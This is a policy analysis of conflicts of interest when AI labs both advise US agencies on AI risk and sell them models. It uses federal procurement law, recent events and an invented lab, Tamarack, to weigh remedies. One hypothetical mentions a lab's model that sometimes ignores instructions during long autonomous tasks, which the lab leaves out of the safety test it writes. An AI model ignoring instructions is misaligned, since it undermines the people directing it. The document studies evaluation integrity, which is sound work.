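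The act also has exceptions. Agencies may consult people individually without forming a committee, for example by inviting four lab executives to a meeting and asking for their separate opinions. The secretary of homeland security can exempt that department's committees after publishing a notice. In 2024 the department set up an AI safety and security board whose members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

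#### Part-time officials and reservists

In June 2025 the Army created Detachment 201, a unit of the Army Reserve for senior technology executives. It commissioned four people as lieutenant colonels:

- Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer;
- Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising another AI company;
- Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Meta;
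- Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir.

The criminal conflict statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, covers reserve officers while they are on duty. It applies when an official participates personally and substantially in a "particular matter", and it treats the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child and an outside employer as the official's own. Weil could not lawfully have helped the Army decide whether to buy ChatGPT, even if he had owned no shares in OpenAI, because OpenAI employed him.

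The phrase "particular matter" leaves more room for policy advice because it excludes broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. It covers a decision about a single contract and can cover a rule for a specific industry, such as AI development. An executive on reserve duty could probably advise on how the Army should recruit engineers, but should not take part in deciding which safety tests AI suppliers must pass.

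Agencies can grant waivers, and the ethics regulations exempt special government employees on advisory committees from some restrictions. These members may take part in a matter that affects an entire industry if their only conflict comes from their outside job and the matter would not affect their employer differently from its competitors. Under this exemption, a lab employee could discuss testing rules for all AI developers, but not a proposed rule that covered only models of a size that the employee's company alone was building.

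Individuals can go to prison for violating the statute, but it doesn't restrict their employers. OpenAI could bid on an Army contract that one of its executives had learned about while in uniform. If the purchase were under the FAR, the contracting officer could treat what the executive knew as unequal access to information. The contracting officer would need to know what the executive had seen on duty, so the Army should record the meetings the executive attends and the documents they see.

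Before an official acts, someone also has to decide whether the statute applies. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was a special government employee until May 2025. The White House said he would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, so it was left to Musk, who had the most to gain, to judge first whether he had one. McKinsey similarly judged its own work when it decided which projects were competitively sensitive.

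#### Comments, lobbying and published proposals

Anyone may answer an agency's request for comments, including a company that the resulting rules or contract terms will affect. In March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all answered the White House's request for ideas for its AI action plan. Agencies assume that commenters have a stake in the outcome and expect competitors to correct each other.

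GSA's new contract clause for AI purchases shows how much influence suppliers can have through public comments. GSA published a draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments from June 17 to August 3. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency received more than 75 comments and made several changes. It largely dropped the term "unbiased AI principles", which several commenters disliked. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause imposes duties on subcontractors only if they handle government data.

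Suppliers helped write terms that will govern their own sales. If GSA had paid one of them to draft the clause, an officer would have had to consider whether that supplier had a conflict of interest. The open process had advantages because the comments were public and came from many companies and from academics. A definition in the final clause resembles one that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, proposed at a listening session in July.

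The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies that lobby above certain thresholds to register and to report every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised, but not what they recommended or which official they met. The act also excludes comments that answer a published notice, participation in committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and material that a company makes public. It mainly covers private calls, letters and meetings, where disclosure is most useful because the public may have no other record of them.

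No conflict rule applies to a proposal that a lab publishes on its own website. For example, President Biden's 2023 order on AI based its main reporting threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model, and a lab could publish a paper urging officials to regulate models by what they can do instead. If officials agreed, the change would affect both the lab and its competitors. Readers can at least see that the advice comes from a company that sells models.

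### Why unpaid advice mostly escapes

If Northgate had offered to write the border agency's detector test for free, the test would have been just as biased. The agency would have had no contract in which to restrict Northgate's later sales, and Northgate would have had less reason to turn the work down.

This result follows partly from section 9.502 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which applies the subpart to "contracts". A conflict over a future purchase arises from the nature of the work on a present contract, which an unpaid adviser does not have. GAO's definition of biased ground rules in *Aetna* similarly covers a firm that sets the rules for one government contract as part of performing another.

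The rules can still cover some unpaid advice. Under section 9.502, a conflict also exists when "factors" create one on the contract an officer is about to award, whatever their source. If a lab's engineers help an agency draft requirements for free and the lab later bids to meet them, the officer could treat that earlier work as one of these factors and exclude the lab under the general principle against unfair competitive advantage.

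The ban on writers of work statements might also apply. It covers "a contractor" that helps to prepare one, and does not say that the help must be given under a contract. A lab that already sold software to the agency would be a contractor in the ordinary sense. The lab would reply that the whole subpart concerns contracts and that the ban was meant for work the government had ordered. Since either reading is possible, an officer would be safer relying on the general principle and documenting how the lab's drafting affected the requirements. The exception for supervised industry representatives would not help the lab, because it applies only to the ban on writers of specifications.

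An older law, the Antideficiency Act, generally bars agencies from accepting voluntary services, mainly to prevent people from working first and demanding payment later. Agencies can accept unpaid help if the volunteer agrees in writing beforehand not to seek payment. An agency that wants unpaid help from a lab could use the same agreement to limit the lab's role in later purchases, though subpart 9.5 doesn't require it to.

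Most unpaid advice has no such document and isn't given with a particular purchase in mind. An officer buying a chatbot in 2027 might not know that a bidder's staff had discussed safety tests with another agency two years earlier. Even an officer who knew would struggle to show that the conversation had shaped the requirements. The link between general policy advice and any one sale will often be too weak for the officer to act on.

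### GSA's AI purchasing terms

GSA's AI contract clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, appears to contain no new rules on organizational conflicts of interest, though it would have been a natural place for them. Will does not describe any such term, and neither does the law firm Wiley in its October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The clause applies when the government buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. GSA issued it as a class deviation from its own supplement to the FAR and plans a formal rulemaking later. The agency was due to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule in November, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

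Some of the terms reduce risks that are close to conflicts of interest. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes a new category called "Government Usage Context", which covers records generated by officials' use of the model that reveal how the government works or what it is planning. Such records could help a lab in a later competition. If an agency's staff spent a month asking a chatbot how to replace a payroll system, the lab might learn about the purchase before its competitors did. Protecting these records would limit unequal access to information.

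The terms on bias cover the model's answers, not the company's advice. A lab must make reasonable efforts to have its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It must also notify the government within seven days of a material change that makes the model's output significantly more biased. The government may run its own automated tests for bias and suspend use of the model at any time. These terms would not apply to a lab executive who urged officials to adopt a test that the lab's model was likely to pass.

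A contracting officer who wants a conflict term in an AI purchase therefore still has to write one under subpart 9.5. The officer can use the new clause for data protection and add a separate provision requiring the lab to disclose any paid or unpaid help it gave with the requirements.

### When the model gives the advice

Officials can now get advice from a lab's product without speaking to anyone at the lab. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI when evaluating bids. An agency could, for example, ask ChatGPT to summarize and score three bids for an AI assistant, including one from OpenAI.

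The safeguards in section 9.505-3 apply to contracts for evaluating offers. An ordinary software license is not obviously one, and OpenAI's employees would never see the bids. But OpenAI trained the model and can change it, so the agency would be relying on one bidder's product to judge all three.

The officer can avoid the problem by having staff score the bids themselves or by using a model whose developer has no interest in the competition. Such a developer may be hard to find, because a lab that is not bidding may still supply a bidder or hold shares in one. If the agency uses a bidder's model, officials should remove the companies' names from the bids and score a sample without the model. They can then compare the two sets of scores before choosing a winner.

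## Applying the rules to a lab that advises on AI risk and sells models

A contracting officer can analyze an AI lab in the same way as any other company that both advises the government and sells to it. The officer establishes the lab's role, finds the income its advice could affect, identifies the type of conflict and chooses a remedy. The four cases below involve Tamarack, an invented lab. In three of them, its customer is a disaster relief agency that plans to spend $200 million on a model for its staff.

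| What Tamarack does | Its interest | Type of conflict | Best remedy | Does current law give the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the agency's safety test for pay, then bids | Winning the supply contract | Biased ground rules | Exclusion from the purchase | Yes |
| Uses its own model to grade rivals' models for pay | Sales it could make if rivals score badly | Impaired objectivity and unequal access to information | A different grader, or strict safeguards | Yes, if it is grading offers |
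| Advises without pay on the threshold at which regulation begins | Its own compliance costs and its rivals' | Resembles impaired objectivity | Disclosure and advice from others | No, the case only borrows the rules' logic |
| Lends the agency an employee who helps draft requirements | Winning the supply contract | Resembles biased ground rules | Keeping the employee out of the drafting | For the employee, usually; for the lab, only in part |

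### Writing the safety test

The agency pays Tamarack $5 million to write a test of whether a model is safe enough for agency staff to use. Tamarack's engineers include direct requests for help with chemical weapons, which their own model reliably refuses. They leave out long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because their model sometimes ignores instructions during those tasks. The agency puts the test in its request for proposals, and Tamarack bids.

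Section 9.505-2 covers this case. Its ban on writers of work statements fits better than its ban on specification writers, because helping to prepare a work statement is enough to trigger it. Tamarack and the agency both knew when they signed that the test would go into the request for proposals. The ban on specification writers probably doesn't fit, because it applies only to complete specifications, and a safety test doesn't cover price, speed or how well a model drafts a report.

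Tamarack would have no better claim to the exemption for developers than Northgate would have had, because it developed its model at its own expense and the test applies to every lab's models. The exception for work statements with more than one contributor is a bigger problem, because the automatic ban would no longer apply if the agency hired a second lab to help. If both labs sold closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, they could agree on a test that no open-weight model could pass. For example, the test could require that the developer be able to cut off a user, which is impossible when anyone can download and run the model.

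An exclusion clause for a model also needs different wording from one for hardware. A clause that barred only "Tamarack 4" would become useless when the lab released Tamarack 5, perhaps a few months later. The clause should cover any model the lab develops, including one built into another company's product. The agency may reuse the test for later purchases, so the exclusion could last until the agency replaces the test, up to a limit of perhaps four years.

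The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register gives drafting evaluation criteria as an example of biased ground rules. But its new subpart would not apply to contracts for commercial products, which might include a standard software license. Because the later purchase could be exempt, a contracting officer would have to put the restriction in the advisory contract. The current subpart applies to both the advisory contract and the later purchase.

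### Grading rivals' models

Suppose instead that Tamarack isn't bidding. The agency pays it to score three rivals' answers to 2,000 questions about disaster relief, and Tamarack uses its own model to score them. If all three rivals score badly, the agency may cancel the competition and hold a new one, in which Tamarack could bid.

Section 9.505-3 requires safeguards when a contractor evaluates a competitor's offers, even if it has made no offer itself. If the agency were testing models it already used, there would be no offers to evaluate, so the officer would have to rely on the general principle about biased judgment. The 2025 proposal would cover that situation expressly. One of its examples is a contractor that reviews, for government approval, products that a competitor delivered under an existing contract.

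Even with the rivals' names removed from the answers, a model may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. Tamarack could also update the model halfway through the grading. The agency should therefore fix the model version in advance, keep every score and have its own staff grade a sample. If the staff's and model's scores agree for two rivals, but the third averages 80 from staff and 71 from the model, the agency shouldn't use the model's scores for that rival until someone has explained the difference.

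Tamarack would also see answers from its rivals' models, possibly including unreleased ones. A lab can train its own model on another company's outputs, a practice called distillation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed evidence that Chinese labs did this to them on an industrial scale, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication. The confidentiality agreements that section 9.505-4 requires should therefore expressly prohibit Tamarack from training on the answers.

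*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. If an agency paid for such reviews while choosing a supplier, it would be hiring each lab to evaluate a competitor. The agency could much more easily defend hiring a reviewer that doesn't sell models.

### Advising on the threshold for regulation

In the third case, officials are deciding how capable a model must be before its developer has to submit it for government testing. Three Tamarack scientists meet with them without pay and recommend a threshold based on a test of hacking skill. The threshold would cover two rivals' open-weight models and Tamarack's largest model, but not the smaller model that brings in most of Tamarack's revenue.

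Tamarack has no contract for this work, so subpart 9.5 doesn't restrict it. Officials can still apply the reasoning behind the FAR's licensing example, which bars a company that helps a regulator judge license applicants from also working for any of those applicants. Tamarack is in effect an applicant helping to write the licensing criteria. The 2025 proposal mentions contractors that help develop policies they may later have to follow, but it too would apply only to contracts.

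Tamarack can gain from the kind of threshold as well as its level. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a threshold based on computing power that rises slowly over time affects only a handful of the largest developers. Measuring dangerous capabilities directly would be more accurate, but every new model would need expensive tests. If those tests cost $1 million per model, testing one model would take 0.01% of revenue for a lab with $10 billion and 20% for a startup with $5 million. Tamarack could recommend capability tests for sound scientific reasons and still benefit from the cost to startups.

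The federal government faced this choice in an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order directs officials to design this framework "with AI developers", but the director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, sets the threshold for which models are covered. This division is sensible because developers can help plan the procedure without deciding which models it applies to.

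Secrecy makes it hard to know how well the division worked. The benchmarking process behind the threshold is classified. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, met at the White House on August 4 to review the framework, and that only they would get its details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirms that the White House had finalized the framework without releasing it. A startup that wasn't at the meeting therefore can't check whether the rules favor the companies that were.

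In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly proposed that labs voluntarily adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 with three drawbacks of basing limits on loss. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. A loss-based limit would therefore probably constrain a lab less if more of its progress came from that stage.

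Either scientist could be right about the measure even if their employer would gain from its use. Both labs published their loss curves, so outsiders have some evidence for judging the dispute. Officials who take private advice on a threshold should ask for similar evidence. Each lab could list which current models, its own and its rivals', would exceed the proposed threshold, and estimate its own compliance costs. Tamarack's list would show that its best-selling model was exempt.

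### Lending an employee

Tamarack lends the disaster relief agency an engineer for nine months and keeps paying her salary. Few of the agency's staff understand language models, so she helps draft the requirements for the $200 million purchase. She then returns to Tamarack, which bids on the contract.

The law is clearest about the engineer. If the terms of her loan make her a federal employee for ethics purposes, the criminal conflict statute bars her from working on a contract that Tamarack could win. The Defense Department's exchange program, under 10 U.S.C. 1599g, gives people on loan from companies that status. It also denies them access to non-public information with commercial value to their employer.

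Whether Tamarack may bid depends partly on who pays for her time. If the agency pays Tamarack, it is buying a service, so the ban on helping to write work statements applies. If Tamarack lends her for free, the officer would do better to rely on the general principle against unfair competitive advantage, as with other unpaid drafting.

The 2025 proposal includes a similar example under biased ground rules, in which a contractor employs someone who helped develop the requirement while working for the government. The example doesn't fit the proposal's own definition, which covers only companies that influenced the requirement while performing a government contract. Tamarack's lawyers would surely cite that definition. If the FAR Council returns to the proposal, it should extend the definition to loans and unpaid help.

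The safest remedy is to have the engineer teach agency staff about the technology and let them write the requirements. If she has already written part of the requirements, a firewall at Tamarack could protect what she learned about the agency's plans, but it wouldn't remove any bias in the requirements. The agency would then have to rewrite them without her or exclude Tamarack.

### Choosing between advising and selling

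If the agency had announced in advance that whoever wrote the safety test could not supply the model, Tamarack would have had to choose. All the figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose the lab makes a 10 percent profit on either kind of work:

- Advising brings in $5 million, of which $500,000 is profit.
- Supplying the model brings in $200 million, of which $20 million is profit.
- With four equally strong bidders, Tamarack has a 25 percent chance of winning, so its expected profit is $5 million before the cost of bidding.
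- Preparing the bid costs $1 million, which leaves $4 million.

Competing is therefore worth eight times as much as advising, so Tamarack would decline to write the test. It would advise instead if its chance of winning fell below 7.5 percent. At 7.5 percent, the expected profit on supply is $1.5 million, and subtracting the cost of the bid leaves $500,000, the same amount Tamarack could earn by advising.

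| Profit on advice | Profit on supply | Cost of bidding | Chance of winning below which advising pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | None | 2.5% |
| 10% | 10% | $1 million | 7.5% |
| 20% | 10% | $1 million | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | $1 million | 20% |

Even the last row, with generous pay for advice and a thin profit on supply, doesn't reach 25 percent. A lab might accept a low profit, or even a loss, to get its model into an agency, as the $1 prices under OneGov suggest. But it would be hoping for later sales, which would make it even less willing to accept exclusion.

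The agency could offer more money. The work costs Tamarack $4.5 million, so a fee of $8.5 million would earn it the same $4 million it expects from competing. The extra $3.5 million is less than 2 percent of the supply contract, and an agency might reasonably pay that for a better test, though it would still lose one of its four bidders.

If advisers are excluded from competing for contracts, advising at the original fee will mainly attract labs that don't expect to win them. Some have weak models, and others can't sell to the agency at all. For example, the Pentagon has barred Claude from its systems, so Anthropic currently has few defense sales to lose by advising. Such a lab may still give good advice, but the agency shouldn't assume that it is neutral.

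Without an exclusion, if writing the test raised Tamarack's chance of winning from 25 to 35 percent, that increase would be worth $2 million. The lab could charge $3 million for the test, lose $1.5 million on the work and still come out $500,000 ahead. An officer should therefore look harder for a conflict when an offer of advice is unusually cheap. Informal advice would cost the lab even less to give. If a few meetings with officials cost Tamarack $50,000, raising its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point would cover the expense.

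To meet the standard for federally funded research centers, a lab would have to give up much more than one sale. The competition ban in the 2025 text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation would keep it from bidding to supply models to agencies. The lab would also have to open its affairs to its sponsor and have no organizational conflicts of interest, which is hard to imagine for a company that sells models to the industries it would advise on. The ban on quantity production might also prevent it from selling its model widely, though the drafters were thinking of physical goods. A lab could instead set up a separate unit as the center and keep selling through the parent company, because the competition ban doesn't cover parents. But that unit could not credibly compare its parent's model with a rival's, and it would probably still depend on the parent for computing power and staff.

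### The argument for separation

A lab can gain from how officials define risk, such as when they adopt a test that its products pass easily or a rule that costs its rivals more. The debate over open-weight models is the clearest current example. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), both labs have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and labs that sell closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, says this could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. The timing adds to the suspicion, since the largest American labs are issuing these warnings while cheaper open-weight models from China cut into their business, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

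Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because their developers can't revoke access or update safeguards after release. Officials can check this technical claim without trusting Anthropic. OpenAI, which has an open model, told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models is not an argument against openness.

Capture by the closed labs doesn't fully explain the federal framework either. 高 reports that administration advisers told the companies on August 4 that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that this exclusion is a mistake, partly because American startups and businesses widely use capable Chinese open models. The closed labs accepted a review that did not apply to many of their rivals. But Meta, Microsoft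 and Nvidia, which had all campaigned against early restrictions on open models, were also at the meeting, and they too had a financial interest in the outcome.

An adviser can have a conflict of interest even if it doesn't get its way. In *Aetna*, GAO ruled against the award even though there was no evidence of favoritism. By that standard, Anthropic has a conflict when it advises on open-weight models, and so does Nvidia, which sells the chips that run them. Officials should check the evidence behind both companies' advice and not let either company make the decision.

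Labs don't always want the same rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version weeks later. A rule that barred both labs from advising would have kept legislators from hearing a useful disagreement.

### The arguments against separation

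#### Only labs have the knowledge

A White House official told Curi that companies have the most expertise in AI and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires. AI companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small and that lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

Much of what labs know comes from access to their own systems, which they can share. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got enough access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Outsiders can evidently do this kind of work if a lab gives them access.

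Officials can also use a lab's knowledge without letting it make the recommendation. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's exception for product data, Tamarack could describe how its model fails on long tasks, let the agency decide whether to test for that, and still bid. Labs' expertise is therefore a reason to consult them, but not to let them write the test or set the threshold.

#### There are too few suppliers

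If four labs can supply a model and one of them advises the agency, excluding the adviser leaves three bidders. At the Defense Department, where Anthropic is already excluded, it could leave only two of the four labs that won agreements in 2025. Having fewer bidders may raise prices, and the agency might lose access to the best model.

Having few suppliers is a good argument against automatic exclusion, but it also makes biased advice more dangerous. A test that unfairly eliminated one supplier would do little harm in a market of twenty but could decide the winner in a market of three. Officers in such a small market need other safeguards. The 2025 proposal would let an officer accept some risk of impaired objectivity if the expected benefit outweighed it and the agency could manage it, but never the risk of unfair competitive advantage. Under that approach, the agency might let Tamarack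 grade rivals' models under close supervision, but it could not simply accept the risk of Tamarack bidding after writing the test.

A lab's warnings may deserve more trust than its other advice.

#### Warnings can run against a lab's interest

A company that says its own product is dangerous may lose customers and give officials reasons to regulate or restrict it. In June 2026, according to 高, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that forced Anthropic to take two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners.

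The same White House official was unimpressed, telling Curi that companies worried about a dire situation could limit their own models. A warning can also advertise a model's power, or lead to rules that hurt a lab's rivals more than the lab itself. Officials can look at who would lose from it. If Tamarack recommends a test that it already runs and its competitors don't, it loses almost nothing. If it reports a flaw in its best-selling model that no rival shares, officials have much better reason to believe it. Either way, they should trust the report of a danger more than the lab's preferred solution, since the solution is where the lab can gain.

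### Practical options

#### Conflict clauses in other transaction agreements

The Defense Department could start with these agreements without new legislation, since it already negotiates their terms. A clause could require a lab to disclose its other clients and its stakes in rivals, and bar it from evaluating competitors' models. If the lab had advised on whether the department should buy more, the clause could also require competition for follow-on production that would otherwise be awarded without it, and the lab could still bid. Fewer labs would refuse to advise under this rule than if advising excluded them from bidding.

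These clauses would not cover unpaid advice, and a competitor could rarely get GAO to review a breach. The department would have to enforce them itself, possibly against a supplier it depends on.

#### Disclosing sales alongside advice

Disclosure takes little work and can cover free advice, comments and private meetings. A lab that recommended a threshold would attach a page listing its federal sales and pending bids, any investments in other developers, and which of its models the threshold would cover. Agencies could ask for this in every request for comments on AI policy.

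The information would help officials decide how skeptical to be, but it would not show them what a better threshold was. Disclosure works best when officials can also get a second opinion.

#### Panels of several labs

The 2025 proposal recommends getting advice from more than one contractor so that an agency doesn't depend on any one of them. A panel would apply the same idea to labs. If Tamarack suggested testing only direct requests about chemical weapons, a rival whose model did well on long tasks would have a reason to object.

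But a panel can't correct a bias that all its members share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, includes no startups or smaller companies, and xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, isn't a member, according to Just Security. Such a group might easily agree on a test that only large companies could afford. Fear of antitrust law also discourages labs from working together, even on security problems they share. An agency should therefore choose the members itself, include developers of open-weight models and people who sell no models, and have its own staff write the final text. If the members disagree, a record of their reasons would be more useful than a vague compromise.

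#### Independent evaluators

An evaluator that sells no models does not compete for contracts to supply them. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but Curi reports that critics have questioned its personal ties to the companies it evaluates. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. An agency that hired METR could handle such ties by asking for different staff on a project, as RAND does when an employee has a conflict.

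Control of information is a harder problem. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public material from METR's October assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers could not check its reasoning.

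Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several organizations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The plan is valuable but voluntary. Henry Papadatos, executive director of the AI safety group SaferAI, told Curi that relying on companies' goodwill isn't sufficient. If an agency hired the evaluator, it could require an unredacted report for officials and a shorter one for the public, and protect the lab's secrets with the confidentiality agreements that section 9.505-4 requires for other advisers. The lab would still have to agree to give access, unless Congress required access or the agency made it a condition of buying the lab's model.

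Google has proposed another arrangement, in which an independent body would verify voluntary safety audits with industry support and federal supervision. If labs paid for the body directly, auditors might hesitate to fail a large contributor. A fixed levy collected by the government would reduce that pressure.

#### More expertise inside government

Every other option works better if the agency employs people who can recognize bad advice. Without them, it can't control a panel, check an evaluator's report or tell whether Tamarack left something important out of a test. A team of 15 specialists at $400,000 each, including overhead, would cost $6 million a year, not much more than Tamarack's fee for one test. Federal pay limits would make it hard to compete with labs for the best researchers, but the agency needs people who can build a model less than it needs people who can judge a test.

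Government experts can face pressure too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the new name of its AI testing center, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center sells nothing, but the White House may want a particular result for political reasons. Publishing the methods before testing starts, and the results as soon as security allows, would make it harder for a lab or a political office to change the findings.
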